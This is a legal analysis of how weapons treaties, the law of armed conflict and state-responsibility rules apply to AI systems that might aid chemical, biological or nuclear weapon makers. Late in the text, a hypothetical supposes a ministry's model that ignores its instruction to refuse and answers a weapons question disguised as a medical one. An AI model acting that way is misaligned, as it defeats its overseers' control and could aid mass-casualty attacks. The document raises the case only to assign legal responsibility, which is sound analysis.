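The treaties are deliberately broad, since a vaccine laboratory needs the virus and a mask laboratory needs the poison. But somebody then has to judge purposes, and the only outward evidence the treaties offer is types and quantities. This works fairly well for chemicals, because nobody needs tonnes of nerve agent to test masks. It works less well for microbes, because a small sample can grow into a large one. It hardly works at all for design work on a computer, which involves a question, an answer and perhaps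 a file, but no stock to measure.

A vaccine group preparing for a pandemic and a weapons group could ask the same question about how bird flu adapts to mammals, in the same words, and get the same answer. Anthropic faced this difficulty with the bird flu researcher who used its Claude models. Only context can then distinguish vaccine work from weapons work, such as who pays for it, who keeps it secret and what else the laboratory buys. An AI company sees very little of that context, while a government sees more, at least for its own laboratories.

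Defensive research makes the problem worse. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (Borkar, Kumar and Connors, 2025), a paper for a competition run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, points out that the tools for defending against an AI-designed pathogen could also be used to create it. The BWC permits defensive work, so a government may honestly describe its project as protective and a neighbour may still doubt it.

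*The INTENT Framework*, a second paper from the Initiative, by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, treats the difficulty of proving intent, and the resulting lack of verification, as the BWC's critical weakness. It cites Russia's 2022 claim to the Security Council that it had evidence of American-backed biological weapons programmes in Ukraine. Other governments rejected the claim and accused Russia of using the treaty to spread disinformation. The BWC had no inspectors who could have settled the matter. AI increases the amount of research that looks ambiguous from outside, and so the material for such accusations.

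### Could an AI model itself be a banned item?

The bans cover some equipment as well as the agents themselves. Article I(2) of the BWC covers "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" designed to use biological agents or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Article II(1)(c) of the CWC counts as a chemical weapon any equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with the employment of" chemical munitions and devices. If an AI model were equipment in this sense, a state could not lawfully keep it. Article III of the BWC would also prohibit the state from transferring it. The parties agreed in 2006 that this article covers any recipient, down to the sub-national level, so publishing the model's weights would seem to be a forbidden transfer.

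There is a reasonable argument that "equipment" in the treaties includes AI models. Neither treaty defines the word or limits it to physical objects. The ordinary rule of treaty interpretation is to read words in light of the treaty's object and purpose, and the BWC's declared purpose is to exclude the use of these agents completely. Modern weapons also depend on software. A program written to steer a drone while it releases a pathogen over a city fits the words "designed to use such agents" quite naturally, and it would be odd to ban the drone but not the program that controls the release.

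However, the key word in both provisions is "use". They concern the delivery of an agent, whereas the worry about AI is mostly that it helps people invent agents, plan the work and make them. The CWC's wording is especially narrow, because the equipment must be specifically designed for its role and directly connected with employing the munition. A model that proposes molecules is far removed from firing a shell. The CWC defines production equipment separately, based on the chemicals in a plant's "material flows", which a robot in a cloud laboratory has but a model does not. General chatbots and ordinary biological design tools also fall outside the provisions because their developers built them for other purposes.

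The better reading is probably that software made to control the release of an agent can be banned equipment, but a model for designing agents is not. The classification is harder when a state trains a model on its own secret weapons data solely to invent new agents, because the model has a hostile purpose but does not itself "use" an agent. The state would be in breach anyway, because building such a model is part of developing a biological weapon. The classification would matter if the state later gave up its programme. Article II of the BWC obliges a state to destroy its banned agents, weapons, equipment and means of delivery or convert them to peaceful purposes. If the model does not count as equipment, the state could destroy the cultures and keep the model.

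Even on the broad reading, the test would be hard to apply to software. An expert can usually tell what a chemical shell was made for by examining it, but an inspector comparing Urbina's drug-discovery model with the version used to find poisons might see only a small difference in the settings. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could make a similar change in private.

### Proposals to redefine biological weapons

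To settle the question, Borkar and colleagues propose that the parties affirm, at a review conference or a special meeting, that biological weapons include "digital systems, computer code" and other means designed to enable the production or use of biological agents for hostile purposes. This definition would cover the weapons-only model in the previous example but not general chatbots, which aren't designed for hostile purposes. They also propose expanding the definition of a biological agent to include organisms that harm "inanimate entities", meaning physical materials and information systems that society depends on.

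The paper gives two main reasons. First, someone might engineer microbes to corrode pipelines or break down concrete, which the paper argues the treaty leaves out because it implicitly focuses on diseases of people, animals and plants. Second, someone might attack biology through computers, for example by hacking a DNA synthesis company so that it makes DNA coding for a toxin instead of the harmless sequence a customer ordered.

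Neither example is clearly outside the existing text. Article I(1) does not mention targets. The phrase about humans, animals and plants comes from the review conferences, where the parties agreed that the ban applies "whether" an agent affects one or another of them. This reads more like an extension than a limit. The American law that implements the BWC already defines a biological agent to include microbes that damage equipment, supplies or material of any kind. In the example of the hacked company, the paper itself describes the cyberattack as a new "method of production", and the treaty covers toxins whatever their method of production.

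The other cyber example falls outside the current definition of a biological weapon, and arguably should. In 2017 the NotPetya malware halted vaccine production at the drug company Merck for months. The proposed wording would also cover code designed to disrupt the production of a "critical biological commodity", so a similar attack might count as a biological weapon even though it involved no agent or toxin. Other laws already punish sabotage, and broadening the term this far would give governments another accusation to make against each other.

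Bijl and colleagues respond to the general case for redefinition by arguing that AI-designed pathogens, automated laboratories and chatbots that help weapon makers all still involve biological agents, so hostile use already falls within the BWC. The definition has lasted because it names no technology. They do not raise a further risk. If the definition named computer code, a government could argue that any later technology falls outside it because the parties did not add it.

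Despite the broad definition, states have disagreed about borderline cases, according to the same paper. After Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, the parties to the treaty disagreed over whether insects counted as biological weapons, and Denmark and the Netherlands said the treaty did not cover them. An agreed statement about AI could prevent a similar dispute over software. It would be most useful if it confirmed what Article I already means, in the style of the 2006 text.

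Bijl and colleagues propose a way to apply the existing definition rather than a new one. Assessors would score a laboratory from 1 to 4 on technical risk, leadership and oversight, negligence, and transparency, then average the scores. The highest tier might justify an investigation. This avoids having to prove intent, but averaging can hide serious problems. A laboratory with excellent paperwork and leadership that handled dangerous agents in secret could score two 1s and two 4s, for an average of 2.5, halfway between "probably peaceful" and "clear violations". An honest but poorly funded laboratory might score worse. Because the scheme rates facilities, it would also miss somebody designing an agent on a laptop.

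Governments have shown little sign of wanting a new definition. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chair submitted in October 2025, does not change the definition in its measures on science and technology. Those measures encourage parties to monitor emerging technologies, share their assessments and try forecasting methods, mostly on a voluntary basis. The group works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal, and more than one party would object to a redefinition.

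### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Nuclear law has no general-purpose criterion for the weapon itself. The NPT's ban on its non-nuclear parties covers "other nuclear explosive devices" whatever their purpose, so one that built a bomb to dig a canal would still be in breach. The ban applies regardless of who or what designed the device. The NPT does not forbid the five recognised nuclear powers to use AI to design better warheads, and the 2017 ban treaty does not bind them.

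The practical controls on nuclear weapons concern uranium and plutonium, because no warhead can be built without one of them. Both materials are well known, so a new warhead design does not fall outside the controls in the way that a new molecule can fall outside the CWC's schedules.

Purpose does matter at one point in the NPT. The treaty bans "manufacture" but does not mention development, so a non-nuclear state that used AI only to work on a warhead design could argue that it had manufactured nothing. William Foster, who led the American arms control agency, told the US Senate in 1968 that manufacture would include building a prototype or making components useful only in a nuclear explosive. He added that facts showing an intention to acquire a bomb would tend to show a breach. This was one government's view, but it has been influential. Under it, design work on a computer would be strong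 evidence against a state that was also enriching uranium with no civilian need for it, although a state could still dispute that design work alone was a breach.

No specific ban prohibits states from developing radiological weapons, whether or not they use AI to design them. The 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism, which applies to individuals, is closer to the general-purpose criterion because its offence depends on intent. But the offence also requires radioactive material or a device, so a person who had only asked an AI system for a design would not have committed it, although national law might still punish the request.

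## Does AI assistance change what is lawful in war?

AI assistance hardly ever changes whether an army may lawfully use a weapon. The law of armed conflict bans chemical and biological weapons outright and judges nuclear weapons mainly by their effects, regardless of how the weapons were made. AI matters more for the duties that surround an attack, such as reviewing new weapons and taking precautions to spare civilians. It also raises the question of when people who supply the technology lose their protection from attack.

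### Chemical and biological weapons

Treaties ban the use of these weapons among their parties, and customary law extends the ban to everyone else. The best-known account of that law is a 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* draws on the study's conclusions and marks whether each rule applies in wars between states, in civil wars or in both. Rule 72 bans poison, Rule 73 biological weapons and Rule 74 chemical weapons. Rule 75 bans riot-control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare. Rule 76 bans herbicides in several situations, for instance when they are chemical weapons. All five rules apply in both kinds of war.

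The bans on poison, biological weapons and chemical weapons have no exception for military necessity or accuracy. With most weapons, a commander can argue that an attack was lawful because it harmed few civilians for a large military gain, but that argument cannot justify a gas attack. Suppose somebody used AI to design a chemical agent that wore off quickly and left no lasting injury. This would weaken the rationale for the chemical ban, which Mauri (2022), in *The Use of CBRN Weapons in Armed Conflict*, traces partly to the weapons' indiscriminate nature and the lifelong damage they do. Using the agent as a weapon would still be illegal because it would be a toxic chemical.

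In 2021, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) decided against spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system, so calling such an agent a police tool would do little to make its use lawful. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2024) called it critical that states uphold that decision. Mauri considers the treaty's exception for law enforcement a weakness, because the line between fighting and policing is often unclear in modern conflicts.

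Customary law matters most in civil wars. When a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, Syria had not yet joined the CWC. It had joined the Geneva Protocol, but states wrote that treaty for wars between themselves. Any rule against using sarin in Syria's civil war therefore had to come from custom, and lawyers argued over how much state practice supported one. The ICRC has no doubt that the customary bans on use apply to all states and non-state actors, as it states in its factsheets *1993 Chemical Weapons Convention* and *1972 Convention on the Prohibition of Biological Weapons*. Nearly every state has now joined the CWC, but armed groups cannot, so custom is still the main international law on which weapons they may use.

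### Nuclear weapons and the 1996 opinion

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons binds none of the states that have them. For those states, the law on using nuclear weapons consists of general rules that apply to every weapon. Distinction forbids attacking civilians and using weapons that nobody can aim at a military target alone. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution requires commanders to do what is feasible to reduce that harm. A further rule forbids causing soldiers more suffering than the military aim makes unavoidable.

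The leading authority on how these rules apply is the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion that does not bind states but carries great weight. The UN General Assembly had asked the Court whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance.

The judges first looked for a specific rule. They agreed unanimously that no treaty or custom authorised the use of nuclear weapons and found, by eleven votes to three, that none banned it completely. Treaties on testing, possession and nuclear-free zones pointed towards a future ban but did not amount to one. No state had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but this did not establish a customary ban, because some states had relied on deterrence throughout and said that the circumstances that might justify use had never arisen.

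Most of the general rules of the law of armed conflict are older than nuclear weapons, but the International Court of Justice held that they cover all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". No state had argued otherwise, and Russia, Britain and the United States had each accepted that the law of armed conflict restricts nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, the law also covers weapons designed by AI.

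The judges found it harder to apply the rules. They thought the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with them, but did not think they had enough to conclude that every use would break them. Britain had given the example of a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas, which might kill few civilians. The judges did not endorse the case for limited use either, and observed that none of the states defending it had said what circumstances would justify such use or whether it would tend to escalate into all-out nuclear war.

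The judges finally answered that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But the Court could not conclude definitively whether it would be lawful or unlawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this answer, and the Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, carried it with his casting vote.

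The tied vote makes the Court look more evenly divided about nuclear weapons than it was. Three of the seven judges who voted against, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, had also voted against the finding that no complete ban existed, so they presumably found the final answer too lenient. If so, at least ten of the 14 judges thought that using nuclear weapons would generally or always break the rules.

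The judges also disagreed about what the answer left open. Bedjaoui, who voted for it, wrote that it should not be read as leaving room to recognise nuclear weapons as lawful, and that a state fighting for survival cannot exempt itself from humanitarian law. Judge Guillaume, who voted against it, thought that states remain free to act where the law gives no guidance, and that the Court had therefore implicitly accepted deterrence. Bedjaoui's reading fits better with the Court's unanimous finding that any use of nuclear weapons should be compatible with the law of armed conflict. But governments can still cite Guillaume's reading, and no international court has settled the point since.

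Several states also dispute how much of the written law applies. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the most detailed modern rules on attacks. *The Geneva Conventions Act (First Protocol) Order 1998* (1998) records that Britain, when ratifying the treaty, declared that the rules it introduced apply only to conventional weapons, not nuclear ones. Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands also declared that the Protocol, or its weapons rules, concerned only conventional weapons, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank's *Aanvullend Protocol bij de Verdragen van Genève van 12 augustus 1949*. Ireland, by contrast, declared that nuclear weapons remain subject to existing international law even if the Protocol does not directly govern them.

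The Court saw no need to decide whether the Protocol covers nuclear weapons. It noted that the Protocol's rules that restate older custom bind every state. The declarations therefore cannot remove a state's duties of distinction or proportionality. They matter for rules that were new in 1977, such as the ban on causing widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage.

AI could supply some of the evidence that was missing in 1996. A government might use it to forecast the casualties and fallout from a small nuclear weapon in more detail, and then argue that a particular strike would be proportionate. This would help with the judges' complaint that nobody had specified the circumstances. It would help much less with escalation, because physicists can check a fallout model against old test data, but nobody has comparable data on how a nuclear-armed government responds to a nuclear strike.

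### Reviewing new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts, and to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The state may not field a weapon that would always be unlawful, and the reviewers must set conditions on the use of one that would be unlawful only in some situations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes the review requirement as one of the few rules of the law of armed conflict that also apply in peacetime.

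The Protocol has more than 170 parties, but fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out the weapons reviews it requires, according to a 2019 estimate that Buchan cites. Those that do usually keep the results secret. The United States has not joined the Protocol and denies that customary law requires reviews, but it conducts them as a matter of policy. Buchan argues that every state has a narrower duty to check weapons before using them, because the Geneva Conventions oblige states to "ensure respect" for the law.

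Whether an AI tool needs its own review depends on whether it counts as a weapon, a means or a method of warfare. A weapon is an instrument of attack. Under the definition Buchan adopts, a means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. A method is the general way a force uses weapons or means.

A model that helps design a weapon probably falls outside all three categories, because the model itself injures nobody and the force's offensive capability grows only when somebody builds and fields the weapon. If a design model counted as a means of warfare, so would the machine tools in a shell factory. The duty to review applies to the weapon instead. Article 36 covers the "study" of a weapon, including research that a state pays a company or university to do, so the review should start while the model is still proposing designs. A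 review of a chemical or biological weapon could only conclude that the weapon is prohibited.

AI-assisted changes to an existing weapon can also trigger a review if they are material. Buchan's example of an immaterial change is making a drone lighter to save fuel. A warhead redesigned with AI to have quite different effects would presumably count as new. Britain or France could argue that Article 36 is one of the rules the Protocol introduced, and so does not apply to nuclear weapons. Reviewing the design would still be the obvious way to check it against the general rules both states accept.

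Tools that help plan the use of a weapon are much more likely to need a review. Buchan concludes that Lavender, an Israeli system that marked suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets, is a means of warfare because it informs targeting, even though people make the final decision. AI that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate is not a means of warfare. By this test, software that recommended where to aim a missile or which warhead to fit would need a review, but a chatbot that drafted supply schedules would not.

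The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a planning tool that is not an integral part of a weapon system could go unreviewed.

An army that buys a commercial chatbot to help choose targets must conduct its own legal review rather than rely on the seller's assurances. But AI companies update their models often, and an update may change the chatbot's advice. Buchan thinks only a material change requires a new review, while Australia favours reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their working life. Australia's approach seems better suited to a model that somebody else can alter remotely, because the army may not know whether a change is material until it has tested the new version.

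### Nuclear plants, chemical plants and AI advice

An army can also release radioactive or toxic material without a weapon of mass destruction, by damaging a plant that contains it. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement cited fighting near the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, and near factories that contain chemicals, as examples of this risk.

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. Even if one of them is a military objective, a party may not attack it if the attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe losses among civilians. A nuclear power station loses this protection only if its electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support. Britain and France declared that they could not guarantee absolute protection to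 installations that contribute to an enemy's war effort. Britain added that it would attack one directly only if a high level of command authorised it.

Article 56 does not list chemical plants or uranium enrichment plants. The Iranian nuclear sites that the United States bombed in June 2025 were not power stations, and the United States is not a party to the Protocol. The ordinary rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to plants outside the list. Bombing a chemical factory in order to poison the town beside it would be an unlawful attack on civilians and arguably a use of chemical weapons.

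Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition store next to a chemical factory. The commander must do everything feasible to check the target and limit the harm to civilians. Britain reads "feasible" as what is practicable in all the circumstances, and it judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. An AI system that forecasts where a toxic cloud would drift adds to that information. If it predicts that the cloud will reach a town, the commander has to weigh the forecast and can hardly claim ignorance afterwards. An army that has a reliable system may have a duty to consult it, though this is untested.

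Relying on a reassuring forecast is riskier. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, argue that people who delegate a task to a machine keep their legal duties. If officers cannot tell what factors the system considered, they cannot be sure that its conclusion meets the legal test, and acting on it may itself break the rules. A forecast of a toxic cloud is easier to check than a judgement that the civilian harm would not be excessive. Specialists can compare the forecast with other models, but whether the harm is excessive is a legal and moral judgement that the commander still has to make.

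Governments broadly accept that the law applies to military AI. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed this by 159 votes to two. In November 2026 the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, argued to the UN Security Council that the conduct of hostilities should stay within human control.

### Civilians who supply technical help

Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The law does not define direct participation, but under guidance the ICRC issued in 2009, an act must meet three criteria to qualify.

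- **Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- **Direct causation.** The act must cause that harm in one step, or be an integral part of a specific operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The act must be designed to support one party to the conflict at the expense of another.

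The requirement of direct causation excludes most technical work from direct participation in hostilities. The ICRC holds that scientists who design weapons and workers who make them remain protected from attack, because someone else has to use the weapon before any harm occurs. Some experts it consulted doubted whether this should hold in extreme cases, such as that of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs. The United States defines direct participation more broadly than the ICRC does, and includes assembling weapons close to the time and place of their use.

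An engineer who trains a general AI model is far from participating directly in hostilities, even if an army later uses the model. An engineer who sits with a military unit and adjusts the model's targeting advice during an operation may well be participating directly. A company employee who customises a planning system for an army over several months falls between these cases. That work seems closer to making a weapon than using one, unless it serves a particular planned attack.

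Technology companies are also civilian by default. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* explains that they and their employees are protected unless the staff carry out certain activities or a party uses the company's property in certain ways. A data centre becomes a military objective if a warring party uses it to make an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. That risk is realistic for a company that runs an army's targeting software but remote for one whose chatbot occasionally answers a soldier's questions, because the enemy would gain little by destroying the chatbot's servers. Even when a data centre is a lawful target, the attacker has to weigh the harm to civilians, which could be considerable if hospitals use the same servers.

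The ICRC urges companies to assess how armies might use their products and to avoid contributing to violations, but this advice is not law. Sari and Evans point out that industry has no obligation to make products that comply with the law of armed conflict. The obligation falls on the state that uses them.

### An armed group with a chatbot

Suppose an armed group is fighting a government in a civil war, and some of its members use a commercial chatbot while making a chemical weapon. The company that runs the chatbot is in another country, and its staff do not know what the group is doing.

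Inside one country, an armed conflict means sustained fighting between a government and an organised group, or between such groups. Riots and isolated attacks are not enough. The fighting here meets this test.

Rule 74 therefore binds the group, although it has signed nothing. But the rule bans the use of chemical weapons and does not mention making them. Until the group uses the weapon, or tries to, it has probably not broken the law of armed conflict. Before that, the members' main legal risk comes from the national law that the CWC requires the government to have. Learning from a chatbot does not change this analysis, because the ban on the weapon is the same as if the members had learned from a textbook or a defector.

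The group's members have no right to fight under international law, so the government may prosecute them just for taking up arms. If they use the weapon, they may also commit a war crime. Government forces may at any time attack members who have a continuous combat role. In the ICRC's view, a person who only makes weapons for the group is still a civilian, whom the government may arrest but not target, unless the work is part of a specific attack. Many armies would reject that distinction for somebody producing a nerve agent. The workshop is a military objective in any case, but the attackers must take precautions against releasing its contents over civilians.

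The company's staff are not taking a direct part in hostilities, because several steps separate the chatbot's answers from any harm and nobody designed the chatbot to help this group against this government. The staff therefore keep their protection from attack, and the company's servers are not a military objective. The law of armed conflict does not require the staff to make the chatbot refuse. Any such duty comes from the law of the company's own country.

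However, an employee who knowingly helped the group prepare a particular attack could lose protection while giving that help, because it might be an integral part of the operation. The employee could also face prosecution. Even so, the government fighting the group could not freely bomb an office in another country, because separate rules restrict the use of force on another state's territory.

If there is no armed conflict, Rule 74 and the rules on direct participation and military objectives do not apply. The government has to treat the group as criminals. Its police may use lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life, and may not bomb the workshop as a military target.

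| | In a civil war | With no armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The group | Custom bans using the weapon; national law bans making it | National law bans both |
| Its members | May lose protection from attack; face prosecution, including for war crimes | Face arrest and prosecution; police may use lethal force only to protect life |
| The company's staff, if unaware | Keep civilian protection; their own country's laws apply | Their own country's laws apply |
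| The government | The CWC and the law of armed conflict | The CWC and human rights law |

The law of armed conflict can apply to some of an organisation's attacks and not to others. International investigators found that Islamic State used mustard gas in Syria in 2015, during the civil war, so Rule 74 applied to the attack. In 2017 Australian police charged two brothers over plots that included releasing toxic gas, planned with guidance from an Islamic State contact. There was no armed conflict in Australia, and the courts tried the brothers under ordinary Australian terrorism law.

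## Must states stop AI systems from helping weapon makers?

International law forbids states from helping most weapon makers and requires them to outlaw such help by people and companies. None of the weapons treaties mentions AI or requires a chatbot to refuse a dangerous question. Whether a government must impose safeguards on AI companies therefore depends on the meaning of general words, chiefly "prevent" and "appropriate", that diplomats chose decades ago.

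### The duties not to help

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bars parties from transferring banned agents, toxins, weapons or equipment to "any recipient whatsoever". It also bars them from assisting, encouraging or inducing "any State, group of States or international organizations" to make or acquire such items. The ban on transfers therefore covers terrorist groups, but the ban on assistance does not mention them. A summary on UNODA's website replaces the list with "anyone", which makes the ban on assistance look wider than what the parties agreed.

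The omission matters for AI because an AI system supplies information, not goods. If a government laboratory ran a chatbot that advised a terrorist cell on making a toxin, no toxin or equipment would change hands, so it would be hard to call the advice a transfer. The cell is also not a state, so Article III, read literally, would not cover the case. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 would, because its first paragraph prohibits "any form of support" for such groups.

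Under Article I(1)(d) of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a party may not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids. "Anyone" includes governments, armed groups and individuals.

The nuclear rules are less uniform. Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) forbids the five recognised nuclear powers to help "any non-nuclear-weapon State" make or acquire nuclear weapons. Because the treaty's cut-off for nuclear status is 1967, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea count as non-nuclear whatever weapons they possess. American help with British warhead designs does not break this rule because Britain is one of the five. The treaty has no general ban on its non-nuclear parties helping others make nuclear weapons. Article II forbids them to make such weapons, or to seek or receive help in making them, but does not mention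 giving help. Article III restricts their supply of nuclear material and equipment, but not advice.

The *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (TPNW) uses the CWC's wording, including "anyone". But no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so the clause does not bind the United States or China, where the best-known AI developers are based.

| Provision | Who must not help | Whom they must not help | Would advice alone be covered? |
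|---|---|---|---|
| BWC Article III, transfer | All parties | Any recipient | Probably not |
| BWC Article III, assistance | All parties | States and international organisations | Yes |
| CWC Article I(1)(d) | All parties | Anyone | Yes |
| NPT Article I, assistance | The five recognised nuclear powers | States that had not tested a device before 1967 | Yes |
| TPNW Article 1(1)(e) | All parties | Anyone | Yes |
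| Resolution 1540, paragraph 1 | All UN members | Non-state actors who attempt to get the weapons | Yes |

### When an answer counts as assistance

None of the treaties defines "assist". The fullest discussion is the ICRC's *The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities*, a briefing note on the TPNW that also draws on practice under the CWC and the landmine treaty. Information can clearly be assistance. The note quotes a leading commentary on the CWC that lists "technological-scientific know-how" alongside money and specialised staff. *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement*, by the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks compliance with the TPNW, also counts expert information as assistance. It would be odd to count a scientist's advice to a weapons programme but not the same advice from an AI system.

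The ICRC says the help must contribute significantly to the banned activity, or be of a kind that normally would. It need not be essential, and the weapon maker need not succeed, but remote or minimal help is not enough. A general description of what nerve agents do, which any encyclopedia contains, would be minimal. Weeks of advice tailored to one user's failed attempts could be significant, even if a determined chemist would have managed without it. The trial by Active Site found no clear effect on whether novices finished the core laboratory tasks, but this does not settle whether help is significant, because the trial measured the average effect on a group and the legal test concerns the particular person who received the help.

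The Ban Monitor adds that the banned activity must be under way or close in time, not just a theoretical possibility. On that view, a government that released a general-purpose model would not be assisting whoever might one day misuse it.

The ICRC's other limit is that a state must be aware, "to a reasonable degree of certainty", that its conduct could contribute significantly to a banned activity. The ICRC infers that this knowledge is enough, without intent, because states negotiating the TPNW did not accept Sweden's proposal to insert "intentionally" before "assist".

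Some governments read such clauses more narrowly. Austria spoke of "knowledge" during the negotiations but later described the clause as covering measures taken "with the object and purpose of actively supporting" banned activities. When Australia joined the landmine treaty, it declared that assistance under that treaty meant "actual and direct physical participation", a test no chatbot answer could meet. The ICRC's reading fits the words "in any way" better, though no court has ruled on how these clauses apply to AI.

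The legal test is what the state's officials knew, so a chatbot's own "intentions" are irrelevant. A government that offers a chatbot to the public knows that a few of its users may want a weapon, but not which ones. The ICRC's main example of knowledge, supplying enriched uranium to a recipient with an active nuclear weapons programme, is much more specific, so general awareness of misuse probably falls short. The position changes if monitoring software flags a particular user and officials read the alert but leave the account open. The state would then know whom it was helping, and the ICRC thinks an omission can be assistance.

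This gives governments an incentive not to look at the alerts, because those that never look are less likely to have the knowledge that puts them in breach. The ICRC answers that the more foreseeable the contribution, the harder it is for a state to deny that it knew.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

Most people who ask an AI system for help with a weapon will be using a private company's product. *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, sets out whose conduct counts as a state's. Its articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as a statement of customary law.

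Three of the articles matter most here. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, such as its ministries, army and police, counts as the state's conduct. Article 5 extends this to other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private company that runs a prison, when they act in that capacity. Article 8 extends it to people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

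The International Court of Justice has interpreted control strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. It did not treat the rebels' violations as American acts, because the United States had not controlled the particular operations in which they were committed.

A private chatbot's answer usually fails all three tests for attributing conduct to a state. The company is not an organ of the state, it exercises no governmental authority when it answers a customer, and no official told it to answer. Government contracts, safety tests or licences do not change this. If supervision were enough, a government that regulated a company would be responsible for more of its conduct than one that ignored it.

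The Ban Monitor takes the much broader view that a state is responsible whenever a company breaches a disarmament treaty on its territory. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's articles, and with the treaties themselves, which would hardly need to require states to pass laws governing companies if states were already responsible for everything companies did. The two approaches may often lead to the same result, because a state that lets a company openly build parts for nuclear warheads is probably breaking its own duty to prevent this, if it has joined the TPNW. But it would be responsible for its own failure, so a state that had taken reasonable measures would have a defence.

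Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit an unlawful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful had the helper done it. This closes part of the gap in the NPT. If one non-nuclear party used a government model to help another design and build a warhead, Article I of the NPT would not apply. But the treaty bans both countries from making nuclear weapons, so the helper would be responsible under Article 16. This would not hold for help to Pakistan, which never joined the NPT and so does not break it by making warheads.

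### Models that governments own, run or direct

If a defence ministry operates a model, the ministry's conduct counts as the state's under Article 4. Under Article 7, this remains true when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The Commission had officials in mind, but the same should hold for a model that ignores its instructions, because the model is the ministry's tool and the ministry chose to connect it to users. The government could not avoid responsibility by showing that it had told the model to refuse.

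Even so, the government would not necessarily have broken the CWC. If a user disguised a weapons question as a medical one and the ministry's model answered it, the answer would be the state's conduct, but no official would have known that the model was helping a weapon maker. The state would have a weaker defence if its own tests had shown that the disguise worked and officials had left the model online.

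State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct the state's. A state-owned firm that sells a chatbot to the public is acting commercially, and the chatbot's answers are not government acts unless the law gives the firm a public function or the government directs the conduct in question. A state is most clearly responsible when it directs the conduct. If a government told a private AI company to give a foreign chemical weapons laboratory an unfiltered model, the company's help would be the government's under Article 8. The government would breach the CWC, and its intent would be clear.

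A government may also lawfully order an unfiltered model for protective work, such as studying what terrorists could learn. But who may use the model, and for what, is then a legal question from the start. Similarly, *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* argues that a state can be responsible before it deploys a military AI system if it fails to ensure lawfulness when developing or buying it.

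### The laws that states must pass

The treaties apply to private AI companies through national law. The CWC imposes the clearest duty. Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, requires each party to prohibit "natural and legal persons" on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids a state to do, and to back this with criminal penalties. Because the treaty forbids states to assist anyone in prohibited activities, national law must also forbid companies, which are legal persons, to do so. *National Implementation Measures*, by VERTIC, a London non-profit that helps governments draft such laws, recommends making assistance, encouragement and inducement separate offences.

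Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of biological weapons on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control. The duty to prevent requires more than a criminal statute, since a state can ban something and do little to stop it. But the article does not mention assistance, so although it clearly obliges a state to stop someone from making a biological weapon at home, it does not clearly oblige the state to stop a company at home from advising someone who makes one abroad.

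The NPT does not require its parties to pass criminal laws that apply to private people. Article 5 of the TPNW requires its parties to "prevent and suppress" banned activities by persons, or on territory, under their jurisdiction or control, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

Resolution 1540 fills most of these gaps. Paragraph 2 requires states to have "appropriate effective laws" against non-state actors seeking the weapons, and against assisting or financing them. An AI company's staff should be breaking the law in every UN member state if they knowingly helped a terrorist group seek such weapons, by whatever means. Each country's criminal law determines what counts as knowing help.

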